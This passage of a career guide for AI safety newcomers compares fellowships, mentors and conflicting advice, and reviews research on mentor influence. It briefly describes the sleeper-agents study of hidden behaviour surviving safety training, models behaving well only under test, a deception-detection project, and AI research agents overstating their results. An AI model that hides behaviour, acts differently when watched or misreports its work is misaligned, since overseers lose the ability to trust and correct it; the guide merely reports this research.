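Nanda also makes applicants do some research before he decides. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, some of whom continue into the full programme. In winter 2023–24, 10 of 30 continued, and Nanda chose them mainly on a two-week research sprint done in pairs. Applications to work with him in summer 2026 closed on 23 December. If he keeps to that calendar, Ruth would have to apply before she leaves her job.

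MATS decided who received extensions in 2025 based largely on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the Research Plan. It accepted 72% of those who applied for an extension in winter 2023–24 and roughly 80% in recent cohorts.

### Who sets the project

At MATS, how fellows' projects are chosen depends on the stream. The defensive cybersecurity mentors assign the direction, while the mentor of one AI control stream proposes several projects but also accepts pitches. Abram Demski discusses topics with his fellows and aims to settle on one by the second week. At the Alignment Research Center, most fellows work on several projects during their stay, and some have more than one mentor.

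Other programmes match people to a specific project earlier. SPAR lists each project with a description and named mentors, so applicants can see what they would work on. AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme, forms teams around projects it has already selected, each with a lead. One project in early 2026 was to start a YouTube channel for short videos.

Some programmes give fellows more say over their project. *Announcing* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025) describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance fellowship, which gives fellows a week to choose a project from a list or design one related to the team's agenda, and then seven weeks to do it. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) describes fellows working on an AI governance project "of their choice", while its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) uses the phrase "under expert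 guidance", which may only be a change of wording.

| Programme | Who sets the project | When |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Mentor and fellow, in proportions that vary by stream | Often in the first two weeks |
| SPAR | Mentor | Before people apply |
| AI Safety Camp | Project lead, with the camp's approval | Before team members apply |
| MIRI technical governance | Fellow, within the team's agenda | First week |
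| GovAI | Fellow, with a supervisor | Varies |

Changing course is probably hardest at AI Safety Camp, because participants join a team formed to do a particular project. SPAR mentees can discuss changes with their mentor, but they applied for a specific project and the mentor chose them for it. MATS fellows have more freedom to change direction, at least in streams where the project hasn't been settled when the programme starts.

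Fixed projects have an advantage for surveyors, though. Ruth can compare more than a hundred concrete project descriptions from SPAR before she applies. If she joins a MATS stream, she commits before she and the mentor have agreed on a project.

### What the list of projects leaves out

Garg collected projects and streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal fellowship. He labelled each with research themes to see which areas the field as a whole is training its next researchers in.

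Counts like these need some care because themes overlap. One SPAR project, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun, aims to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop the model before it acts. SPAR tags the project as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out a network's internal mechanisms), so it could add to three totals.

A list of projects also doesn't show how many people work on each. Nanda had 10 fellows in winter 2023–24, when the average MATS mentor had about three. Such a list would count his stream the same as a part-time SPAR project.

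MATS has instead measured its concentration by what its fellows work on. In winter 2023–24, 44% of their research was on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17% on oversight and control. Staff thought interpretability was overrepresented and planned to reduce it to 35% the following summer and increase oversight and control to 27%. They worried that a programme with about 60 fellows, in a field they put at roughly 500 technical researchers, could unintentionally steer the whole field. MATS now has twice as many fellows in a cohort, though the field has grown too.

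A commenter who works in AI policy wanted many more places in governance, and argued that MATS couldn't treat its fellows' interests as a given because it had chosen both the fellows and the mentors. Kidd answered that MATS had approached 25 governance researchers for its next two cohorts, and that the main constraint was a shortage of available mentors.

A fellowship's project list may include many interpretability projects because the work is important, because it suits short fellowships, or because many interpretability researchers like mentoring. The number of openings is therefore not a reliable guide for newcomers to which agenda is best.

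But the openings do affect their chances. At SPAR's acceptance rate of about 20%, someone who applied to four projects had roughly a 5% chance at each, if the chances were equal and independent. An applicant who wants an agenda with only one project on the list would therefore have about a 5% chance of working on it, and no choice of mentor. They should probably apply to a neighbouring agenda too, or write directly to researchers who aren't on any list.

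### Choosing a stream

Ruth could start by crossing out any stream for which she can't write half a page of the Research Plan. In it, she needs to name the threat and explain, in terms she believes, how the work might reduce it. She doesn't have to think the agenda is the best one. MATS will ask for the plan anyway, and reviewers who don't know her will use it to help decide on her extension.

Next, Ruth can test her fit. Nanda recommends a weekend project, and a stream's selection task is often a good one, since the mentor has designed it to resemble the work or the thinking behind it. Someone who finds Dalrymple's question about stochastic hybrid systems tedious learns within five minutes that the agenda may not suit them. For agendas without such a task, Apart Research's *About* advertises weekend research sprints that anyone can join. The sprints have had more than 8,700 participants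 and 1,700 submitted projects, about five people per project, so she would probably also find out how she likes working with others. Since slower agendas do badly in weekend tests, she should ask a researcher in the field what a normal first weekend looks like before she rules one out.

Then she should talk to past fellows, ideally including one who didn't continue with the mentor. MATS says that mentors vary considerably in how much they influence project choice, how closely they attend to detail, how much they emphasise results over process, and how available they are. She can learn about all four more easily from a fellow than from a mentor's page.

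| What to ask a past fellow | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who chose your project, and could you have changed it? | In winter 2023–24, mentors most often shaped a project, but some assigned the topic |
| How many hours a week did you get, alone and in a group? | The median fellow that winter reported two hours of contact |
| Did your mentor look at your data and code, or only discuss strategy? | Beginners need to learn to run experiments before they can use strategic advice |
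| What happened when you disagreed? | Nanda's way of learning taste requires a mentor who explains their reasons |
| What did the research manager pass on? | It affects how openly a fellow can discuss problems |

Applicants can still find some of these answers on mentors' pages. On his MATS page, *Arthur Conmy*, Conmy says he meets fellows as a group for an hour a week and often schedules extra meetings. He also says he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast, which should matter to a beginner.

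### Attention, fame and agreement

Suppose Ruth gets two offers for a 12-week programme. A famous mentor offers a weekly hour shared by four fellows, and a lesser-known one offers two hours a week alone. If the famous mentor divides the time equally, she will get three hours on her own project in total, compared with 24 from the other mentor.

The comparison is a little unfair to the famous mentor, because Ruth would also hear judgments on three other projects, and Nanda's exercise of predicting a mentor's answer works just as well on someone else's idea. But with the famous mentor, nobody would look closely at her mistakes, and she has no research experience, so she should probably choose the 24 hours with the lesser-known mentor if that mentor does good work. She can check this by reading two of the mentor's papers and whatever their past fellows produced.

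In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that taking another fellow would slow their own projects. So if a mentor has many fellows, Ruth should ask who will answer her questions day to day. It might be a co-mentor or a former fellow, which could work well.

A mentor's fame can also help a fellow find work. MATS says that fellows in its largest combined stream often get long-term jobs at organisations like Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI, where some of the stream's mentors work. Those fellows were already strong candidates, so it's hard to tell how much the mentors' names helped. Someone who can already run experiments might reasonably value access to an employer more than a few hours of a mentor's attention.

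If Ngo is right that newcomers should look for the best mentor first, agreement with the mentor's agenda matters least at the start. It matters more for an extension, when the fellow may spend another year on the work with less supervision. Ruth could accept a mentor she half agrees with for 12 weeks, then require closer agreement before she extends.

### Posts that cover several agendas

Newcomers who want paid work without committing to one agenda have a few other options. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream in which fellows work as junior grantmakers for a funder that gave more than $150 million to technical AI safety in 2025. They investigate grant proposals with a mentor, look for gaps that a new organisation could fill, and help plan the team's strategy. The job requires them to compare agendas, and funding depends on their conclusions.

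Research managers also see several projects at once, and they hear every week what is going wrong in them, including failures that never reach a paper. But 40% of the mentors who worked with one in winter 2023–24 suggested that their manager could have more research experience, so a short contract in the role would be better for someone who has already finished a project than for a complete beginner.

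Both jobs teach people to judge research without doing much of it. A newcomer who wants to become a researcher would still have to learn to run experiments, and might find they aren't good at it.

### When the only offer is a second choice

Second-choice offers are common enough that some mentors plan for them. Conmy says he will interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with. They have already shown they can do interpretability research, so they lose less by changing mentors than by starting again in another field.

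If Ruth wants to work on scalable oversight but only Conmy's interpretability stream accepts her, she should ask which projects are possible before she answers. His stream tests interpretability techniques on safety problems and compares them with simpler methods. Someone who doubts that interpretability will be useful could do good work there, and a negative result would be valuable.

She should also treat the offer as a commitment of only 12 weeks. Larkin lists a MATS stipend of $1,250 a week, or $15,000 for the summer, and the programme provides housing. Ruth's savings run out in July, so turning the offer down would be expensive. She would finish in August and, if the dates follow those of 2026, could apply to the winter rounds of ERA and LASR Labs, two fellowships in Britain whose applications closed in mid-September. By then she would have a project to show and a mentor who could recommend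 her.

*Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) collects advice from conversations at a conference in Oxford, which also favours accepting a second-choice stream. It summarises the advice as doing things, "ideally with other people", because newcomers need to hold views and update them quickly. A second-choice stream usually provides colleagues who will argue with those views, whom newcomers usually lack if they spend another three months alone.

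Ruth should still refuse an offer if the mentor assigns the project, past fellows say they rarely saw the mentor, and she can't write an honest theory of change for the work. She would be giving up 12 weeks for a line on her CV, and could use those weeks better on a part-time project with someone who has time for her. A grid published with *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* can help her find one. It sorts programmes by track and by how prepared an applicant should be. Its creator filled it in with the AI model Claude and calls the placements "somewhat vibes based", so she should check each programme's requirements before applying.

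## Why senior researchers give opposite advice

Nanda would have Ruth running experiments within a month, while Wentworth thinks nothing replaces years of technical study. Both have trained many newcomers. They disagree largely because they believe different things about the field, and a newcomer who knows those beliefs can ask which seem true.

### Does alignment lack ideas, or people to carry them out?

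Ethan Perez of Anthropic has worked with fellows at MATS and elsewhere. In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, he describes two ways of choosing a project. Sometimes he starts from a method or result that looks promising and works out where it leads, which people in the field call *forward-chaining*. At other times he starts from a problem and asks what would solve it, which is the back-chaining that MATS teaches.

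Perez forward-chained into a small project on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether people are testing it. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. Perez knew that people cared about this, but he hadn't ranked it against other problems or spent even half a day reading about it. He thought of a question, asked a model, and found the response interesting. After about a day of experiments like this, he typically writes up the results with a guess at why they matter, and uses colleagues' reactions to help decide whether to continue.

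Perez's example of back-chaining is the "sleeper agents" project. He and his colleagues wanted to know whether standard safety training removes hidden bad behaviour from a model that already has it. To test this, they had to build such a model, and they couldn't find out from a quick experiment which kind would be worth building. Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about that, which helped them settle on the design. In some cases, the training failed to remove the behaviour.

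Perez uses both approaches, often within one project, but he thinks alignment researchers underrate forward-chaining. He has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment and lose heart because somebody has a good criticism of every idea, when they could have trained a model on their idea in an hour.

One commenter said this would lead to mediocre projects. If researchers pick whatever is quick and already under discussion, someone else would probably have done much the same work without them. Perez replied with caveats he thought he should have given in the interview. He said people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He likes forward-chaining partly because he thinks some existing agendas are fairly promising but have too few people working on them, so a fast researcher could double the good work on one. He said it is the wrong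 approach for anyone who thinks those agendas are unpromising or already get too much work. He guessed that he and the commenter really disagreed about whether alignment is short of ideas or of execution.

A made-up calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that if Ruth spends a year on existing agendas, she raises the chance that people finish them in time by 0.1 percentage points, which helps only if those agendas would work. If she instead spends the year looking for a new agenda, she has a 0.05% chance of finding one that works, which matters only if the existing ones wouldn't.

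| Chance that existing agendas would work | Value of a year on them | Value of a year looking for a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |
| 5% | 0.005 points | 0.048 points |

An adviser who believes the first row should tell her to join a team, and one who believes the second should tell her to look for something new, even if they agree about everything else.

But the calculation overstates a beginner's chance of finding a new agenda. None of the five people in Refine found a radically new direction, and Wentworth now wants recruits with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. If Ruth's chance is a tenth of what I assumed for a typical searcher, the two options are about equal even in the second row. So someone can believe that the field desperately needs ideas and still tell most beginners to learn a craft first.

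David Africa, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a third answer in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). He thinks the main shortage is of people who can turn a vague worry into a precise question, for example by defining "deceptive alignment" exactly enough that a test for it would measure the right thing. In three of the five agendas he looked at, the researchers explicitly said they hadn't found the right questions. Perez had similarly noticed that people often discuss an area for a long time without anyone turning it into an experiment.

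If they are right, a newcomer needs some of what each route teaches. Ruth learns from reading what the worry is and from practice what an experiment can settle. She would learn little about connecting the two in a stream where the mentor gives her a finished research question.

### The job the advice prepares for

Some advisers are thinking about how a newcomer can get hired next year, and others about what the field will need later. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in the last quarter of 2025, and their answers suggest that the two questions are becoming different.

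MATS sorts people into three roles. *Iterators* run experiments and develop ideas within existing agendas, *Connectors* create new lines of research, and *Amplifiers* manage projects and support other people's research. Technical employers strongly preferred Iterators at the time, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work.

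This differs from MATS's previous report on the subject, published in May 2024. In a comment on the new one, its author recalled that Connectors used to be less in demand because a typical organisation had one founder with a new agenda and everyone else iterated on it. "Join a team and execute" was therefore good advice for most of the jobs that existed when Ngo wrote his *AGI safety career advice*.

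If Ruth starts MATS in June 2027 and gets an extension, she will reach the job market between February and August 2028, after the two years are up. An adviser who tells her to become a fast experimenter may be basing that advice on the jobs she could have got in 2025.

She should still do the experiments. The employers in the MATS Research interviews were short of senior people to supervise juniors, so they wanted recruits who needed little supervision. They relied mainly on having worked with someone or on a trusted colleague's reference. Many found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. A surveyor with no mentor has no such reference, and an apprentice's may not be convincing after one summer project. An extension helps, which is a practical reason to join an agenda early and stay a while.

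The same employers said that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. They also recommended that researchers learn which threats are plausible, which agendas address them, and what each agenda assumes. Ruth's comparison table covers nearly the same things.

These are impressions from 23 conversations, and employers can be wrong about what they will want. A reader asked whether anyone had checked the 2024 report's predictions, and worried that jobs for Connectors might never appear. The author said MATS hadn't formally checked, but thought they had been directionally right. If AI agents do the experiments, each Connector may become more valuable, but an organisation may still need only one or two.

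Other advice differs because it prepares people for different careers. *Advice for entering AI safety research* says that papers matter more than grades, that working on other people's ideas is probably good at first, and that a useful project needn't involve AI safety. This makes sense for its intended readers, who are applying to graduate school, but it would be odd advice for someone with 26 weeks of savings who wants to know whether debate can work.

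Frontier AI companies also have safety jobs that neither route prepares people for. According to MATS Research, the people in these jobs build safety methods into products without making the products worse at anything else. Outsiders can't practise this, and the companies fill most of these jobs from their own engineering staff. If Ruth is a senior engineer, her experience from her old job may help her more there than a paper or a good knowledge of the agendas.

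### What AI agents leave for juniors to do

AI agents now do much of the work that apprentices used to learn from. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* that the vast majority of people he met at frontier labs coded entirely through AI systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models can complete tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. That task length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach roughly 270 hours by November 2027, slightly more than the 260 hours Ruth could put into her SPAR project.

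Agents did much worse in 2026 when nobody gave them a well-defined task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

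The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dismissed them based on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, though they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, many of which the human reviewers later raised too, the agents mostly added caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

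Epoch AI, a research group, tested invention more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that the models had never seen. In the human-designed method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

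Most of these failures involve skills that Nanda says take weeks or months to learn, such as knowing when to drop a project and recognising a bad idea. The agents are already good at the skills he has beginners practise first. His ordering still describes how people learn, but employers have less and less reason to pay someone who has learned only those first skills.

AI may soon have the slow skills too. Both tests used models that the companies have since surpassed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models scored 65% on average on Epoch's own routine work, which includes planning research projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic puts the human share of directional decisions below 10%. Those few decisions could still be the ones that matter most, but Ruth shouldn't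 build a ten-year plan on that possibility.

### Cheaper experiments, fewer apprenticeships

Automation makes it much easier to survey the field by running experiments. Ruth's survey plan gives her four weeks to repeat two small published experiments, and with agents she might manage one in each of the four agendas. Perez treats a month of preparation before the first experiment as a warning sign in a project. If an agent can cut that month to a few days, a newcomer can try agendas that used to require too much preparation.

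Some researchers already use agents to explore. *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk* (Kendiukhov, 2026) advises people working on AI safety to keep agents running until they use up their allowance, even on ideas that look unpromising. Kendiukhov's own agents have sometimes found interesting things this way, some of which ended up in published papers.

But he could tell which results were interesting. A beginner who gets an overstated write-up from an agent may believe it and get the wrong impression of the whole agenda. The MATS Research interviews describe the same problem in programming, where senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. So running experiments with agents is most useful to people who have already done some of that work themselves. Ruth should probably do her first experiment largely by hand,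 and predict the result of every later one before an agent runs it.

Agents also don't remove the work of understanding a new area. Perez advises juniors against splitting their time between projects, because a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes close to nothing. Keeping up with the papers, meetings and code takes about 20 hours, so someone working 30 has roughly 10 left to make progress. An agent can take over much of the code, but Ruth still has to understand what she is testing. Trying four agendas one after another would be better than trying them all at once.

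It would be a mistake for a newcomer to let a model choose her agenda. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that when Averroes Labs had 120 AI agents each pick an AI safety project, their choices were as crowded as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects. People spread out far more. If she asks a popular model what to work on, she may get the same answer as many other newcomers and a lot of agents that could do the work faster.

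The gloomier argument is that automation will leave fewer places to learn. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Africa wrote in March 2026 that AI would do nearly all well-specified alignment work within 6 to 12 months, and that funders should stop paying for people to do it. He wanted them to back researchers with good taste. But most people develop taste through years of ordinary research, and if every funder followed this advice, it would be unclear where the next group of such researchers would come from.

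Mentors have a similar incentive. Most MATS mentors already expected another fellow to slow their own projects, and an agent that runs experiments overnight makes a fellow look less useful by comparison. A mentor might still take fellows to train future colleagues, or because funders pay for it. So far, MATS has been adding places for fellows.

If places do become scarce, that is a reason to take a good one while it is available. It is also a reason to ask a mentor which decisions the fellow will make, since someone who spends the summer carrying out detailed instructions is practising what the agents already do well.

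### The people who give advice

Even advisers who agree on all of this have seen different careers, including their own. Newcomers mostly hear from people who succeeded, and those people tend to recommend what worked for them.

Suppose 900 people join an agenda early and 2% of them become well-known researchers, while 100 people work on their own first and 6% of them do. That makes 18 well-known researchers who joined early and 6 who started on their own. If each recommends their own route, three quarters of them will recommend joining early, even though that route succeeds a third as often. In reality, joining early could just as easily have the higher success rate, since nobody has counted the people who tried either route and left.

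Some advisers correct for this. Benson-Tilsen doesn't especially recommend the decade he spent on the core of the problem, and Wentworth lowered his opinion of short training programmes after running one. It is less clear whether Perez does. Early on, he would spend a month reading and thinking before choosing a project, which is roughly what he now warns juniors against. He may have learned that this was a waste of time, or the reading may be why he can now think of a worthwhile question without looking anything up.

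Henry Sleight, one of Perez's interviewers, asked whether quick experiments work for Perez because he has good intuitions about alignment. Perez didn't think his intuitions were especially good. He said he knew broadly which areas people considered relevant, and that it helped to work at Anthropic, where colleagues are drawn to certain kinds of problems. A newcomer working at home has neither advantage. Perez also said that pure forward-chaining will probably work less well for juniors unless a mentor can give them a good direction or tell them whether theirs makes sense.

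Experience also goes out of date. Morris (2026), in *Zen and the Art of AI Research*, writes that many researchers who started before very large models still design methods that work at a small scale but will obviously fail at a larger one. Career advice can go out of date too. Ngo and Perez were both advising people before agents could do a day's programming on their own.

Advice also depends on whom the adviser is trying to correct. Suppose the right amount of reading before a first project is four weeks. One newcomer plans to read for twelve weeks and another for one, and both follow advice to halve that time. The first ends up reading for six weeks, which is much closer to the right amount. The second, who was already planning to read too little, starts the project after three or four days.

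Perez tells people to consider whether his advice applies to them, but this is hard to judge for yourself. Someone who loves reading will find good reasons to read more, and someone who finds it dull will readily believe that it's a trap. Ruth could check by looking at what she did last month. If she has notes on nine agendas and no code, she should listen to Nanda. If she has three finished experiments but can't explain why they matter, she should listen to the critics.

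The advice newcomers hear in person seems to favour doing things. The Oxford notes by Madeleine L, mostly from one-to-one conversations in September 2026 at EAGxOxford, a conference for people interested in effective altruism, recommend doing things with other people in order to change one's views faster. That reason is closer to the case for surveying the field first, although the advice can sound like the case for joining an agenda early.

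This is one person's selection from one conference, so it can't show what advisers in general think. Madeleine L also mixed the advice with earlier thoughts of her own. She suggests treating it as possibilities to test, which is a good way to treat most of the advice in the table below.

| Adviser | Advice | Assumption behind it | Whom it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Find the best mentor you can, even on another topic | Good teachers are scarcer than good topics, and skills carry over | Someone with no research experience and a choice of mentors |
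| Nanda | Learn the basics for a month at most, then do short projects | Quick feedback teaches more than reading | Someone entering an experimental agenda who tends to over-prepare |
| Perez | Try quick experiments and work out their importance alongside | Some existing agendas are promising and short of people | Someone whose mentor or colleagues will say when a direction doesn't matter |
| Wentworth | Break your own plans and build deep technical knowledge | Most current work avoids the hard part of the problem | Someone with a strong technical background who can afford slow progress |
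| Employers in the MATS Research interviews | Execute well now, and develop taste and a broad view | AI will take over more of the daily experimental work | Someone who will be looking for a job in 2028 |
| Africa | Pay for judgment and precise questions, and leave well-specified work to AI | AI will soon do nearly all well-specified work, but won't replace taste as quickly | Funders, and researchers who already have a record |
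| Morris | Combine reading with building, and don't worry much about the first topic | The basics of AI change slowly | Someone who wants to become an AI researcher and can change topic later |
| People Madeleine L spoke to | Do things with others, and hold views you can change | Views improve fastest when other people can challenge them | Someone who has mostly been reading alone |

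## How deeply a first mentor shapes a researcher

A newcomer can compare several advisers, but she usually has only one mentor at a time. If that mentor's outlook stays with her for decades, her choice of a first stream matters far more than its 12 weeks suggest. If the influence fades within a year or two, she can join almost any competent mentor and change course later.

*Mentor imprinting* is the lasting effect of an early mentor on a researcher's topics, methods and assumptions. A fellow shows imprinting if she carries on as she did under her mentor once she is free to do something else. Working on her mentor's problem during a summer fellowship doesn't count, because that is what she signed up for. The assumptions are of two kinds worth distinguishing, standards of evidence and beliefs about what matters.

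| What may last | Example from a first stream | What it might look like five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | She studies how models represent deception | She keeps choosing such projects when nobody assigns them |
| Methods | She looks inside a model before testing its behaviour | She does this even where a behavioural test would be quicker |
| Standards of evidence | She trusts a result once it holds on two models | She judges other people's papers by the same rule |
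| Beliefs about what matters | She thinks hidden goals are the main danger | She still thinks so, for her old mentor's reasons |

A researcher can lose some of these and keep others. She might leave interpretability for AI control after a year but still judge every result as her interpretability mentor taught her to, which could be good if the mentor was careful. People who warn against joining an agenda early are mostly worried about the last row, because those beliefs determine which agenda a researcher works on and no quick experiment will correct them. However, most of the research is about topics, because they are by far the easiest of the four to count.

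### People choose mentors they already resemble

Suppose ten fellows finish an interpretability stream and eight call interpretability the most promising agenda, while only three in ten fellows in other streams agree. That gap alone doesn't show that the mentor changed anyone's mind, because eight of the ten may have already thought so when they applied.

People apply to streams whose work appeals to them, and mentors pick applicants who seem to care about that work. So even if a researcher still resembles her first mentor after 20 years, they may have been alike before the mentorship began.

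Selection can also hide a mentor's influence. Applicants who are already certain that interpretability will work can't become much more certain, so even a very persuasive mentor would barely change the beliefs of a stream full of them. Measuring a mentor's effect on beliefs therefore requires looking at fellows who arrived with doubts.

### What advisees pick up without choosing it

The best evidence that advisers change people, rather than just attracting people like themselves, comes from a study of patenting among academic biomedical scientists. *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Liu, Stuart and Azoulay, 2017) tracked the scientists' training and later work. It starts from the premise that people choose each other for the few things that matter most to the relationship, and are then exposed to everything else about each other. A young biologist might pick an adviser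 for his work on a certain protein and discover only after joining him that he patents his findings. If she later files patents herself, his influence is a more likely explanation than it would be for her work on the protein, because she chose him for that work.

Self-selection is still a possible explanation, since students with a commercial streak may prefer certain kinds of laboratory. Liu and colleagues addressed this in two ways. They gave more weight to scientists whose adviser was an unlikely match for them, so that the advisees of patenting and non-patenting advisers were similar on the characteristics in the data. They also used an *instrumental variable*, which affects whether a person patents only by affecting which adviser they end up with, a bit like a lottery that decides some of the matches. Both methods, along with qualitative evidence, supported the conclusion that young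 scientists adopted their advisers' orientation towards commercial science.

This evidence has limits. Weighting only corrects for recorded differences, and nobody can fully check that an instrument has no other effect. An advisee may also have learned how to file a patent without coming to value patenting more.

But the mechanism fits alignment fairly well. Ruth might choose a mentor for his interpretability research. He will also have opinions on how soon dangerous AI will arrive, whether safety researchers should work for AI companies, and which other agendas are a waste of time. She never compared mentors on these questions, and she may absorb his answers in casual conversation. Liu and colleagues' reasoning suggests that she should watch for his influence on these questions more than on the topic she chose him for.

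### Do protégés do better by leaving their mentor's topics?

Several larger studies instead examine what kind of researcher does well after training. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used academic family trees covering nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published more than 1.1 million papers. It compared protégés of mentors who later won scientific prizes with similar protégés of other mentors. The future prizewinners' protégés were two to four times as likely to win a prize themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences, or become what Uzzi, speaking to Chemistry World, called a "superstar", which in citations meant the top quarter of their field.

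The timing of the prizes helps with the selection problem, because a student can't choose a mentor for a prize the mentor hasn't won yet. It doesn't remove the problem, because a perceptive student may notice the same qualities that the prize committee notices ten years later, and perceptive students probably do well whoever mentors them.

The most successful protégés worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. In a Kellogg Insight article, Uzzi advises mentees to use their mentor's tacit knowledge to break new ground. If he is right, the methods and standards in the table are worth keeping even after leaving the mentor's topics. But the protégés Ma and colleagues studied chose for themselves whether to leave those topics. The most able protégés may be the ones with the confidence to leave, in which case telling everybody else to leave wouldn't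 help.

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, looked more closely at how far mentees move from their mentors' topics. They analysed more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they linked papers that other papers had cited together and treated each dense cluster as a topic. This let them sort a mentee's work into the mentor's main topics, the mentor's side topics, and topics on which the mentor had never published.

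Few mentees worked only on new topics. The top 20% by citations were more likely than the rest to mix the mentor's topics with new ones, and citations were highest for mentees whose work was a moderate distance from the mentor's. Mentees who surpassed their mentors typically became known early for work on one of the mentor's side topics. Xing and colleagues found the same peak at a moderate distance when they measured distance by the meaning of the papers instead of by citations.

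In their data, the average mentee's total citations from new topics overtook those from the mentor's main topics only after about 20 years. Part of that delay comes from the method rather than the mentor's influence. A single paper written with the mentor during training puts the mentee into one of the mentor's topics, and running totals favour whatever a person started first. People also stay with topics for ordinary reasons, such as already owning the equipment.

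Newer work suggests that timing matters. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) covers 239,931 mentor-mentee pairs in the biosciences. It measures the share of training topics that mentees returned to in the first three years after training, then counts their later papers in highly cited journals. Mentees who returned to six out of ten topics, rather than five, published about 3.7% more such papers in years 4 to 10 and about 2.5% more in years 6 to 20.

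Over 20 years, the pattern reversed. Among people who published in these journals at all, those who returned to more of their training topics published about one fewer paper there per year. This figure is harder to interpret because Zeng and colleagues measured the topics and the papers over the same period, so neither clearly came first. They say all their results are observational and don't establish causes.

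There was a similar reversal among mentees who worked closely with their mentor. Those who co-wrote a larger share of their training papers with the mentor were more likely to publish in highly cited journals during training, but did slightly worse afterwards. For each extra tenth of their training papers co-written with the mentor, those who still published in these journals published about 4% less in them over the next five years. The chance of publishing there at all fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

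Together, these studies fit a pattern in which researchers stay close to their mentor at first and move away gradually. But the studies measure success, and a researcher can succeed on a completely new topic while keeping all of her mentor's assumptions, so a protégé who leaves may be as deeply shaped by the mentor as one who stays.

### A second mentor

*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, many of them neuroscientists, who had both a graduate and a postdoctoral mentor. It compared the wording of abstracts to measure how much each trainee's work resembled each mentor's, excluding papers the trainee and mentor had coauthored. Trainees counted as having continued in academic research if they later trained at least one student or postdoc of their own, and about 60% did not.

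Those who continued tended to have two mentors whose work differed, and to resemble both. Liénard and colleagues call this intellectual synthesis. In their statistical model, however, the difference between the two mentors contributed only about a fifth as much as the postdoctoral mentor's record of training people. Synthesis may also partly reflect ability, since a graduate student who can win a place in a distant field is probably unusually good.

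They found that similarity to the postdoctoral mentor helped predict who would continue in research, while similarity to the graduate mentor did not improve the prediction once the model included the other factors. So a first mentor's influence may matter less than it seems at the time, at least for staying in research. But people know better what they want by the time they choose a postdoc, so some of their similarity to that mentor may reflect choice rather than influence.

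A mentor can also have a lasting effect through their collaborators. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) reports that students of late-career advisers were more likely than students of early-career ones to keep working with their adviser's collaborators in the five years after the PhD. In most fields this held even after allowing for how much the adviser collaborated. Those collaborators may be useful, since Xing and colleagues found that mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more citations in all three sciences. But the collaborators may also share the mentor's views, so a researcher could leave a mentor and still hear the same opinions regularly.

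This is a reason for Ruth to choose a second mentor who is quite different from her first. That would take less effort than surveying the whole field in advance, and she would learn what her first mentor's assumptions were by working with someone who doesn't share them.

### What MATS has asked its fellows

The fellowships have measured much less. After the summer 2023 cohort of 60 fellows and 15 mentors, MATS asked fellows how much of the programme's value had come from their mentor, and 61% said half or more (Rocket, Gil and colleagues). The next winter, MATS asked a different question. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reported that 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme and half of the rest chose their fellow participants. Both surveys are about three years old.

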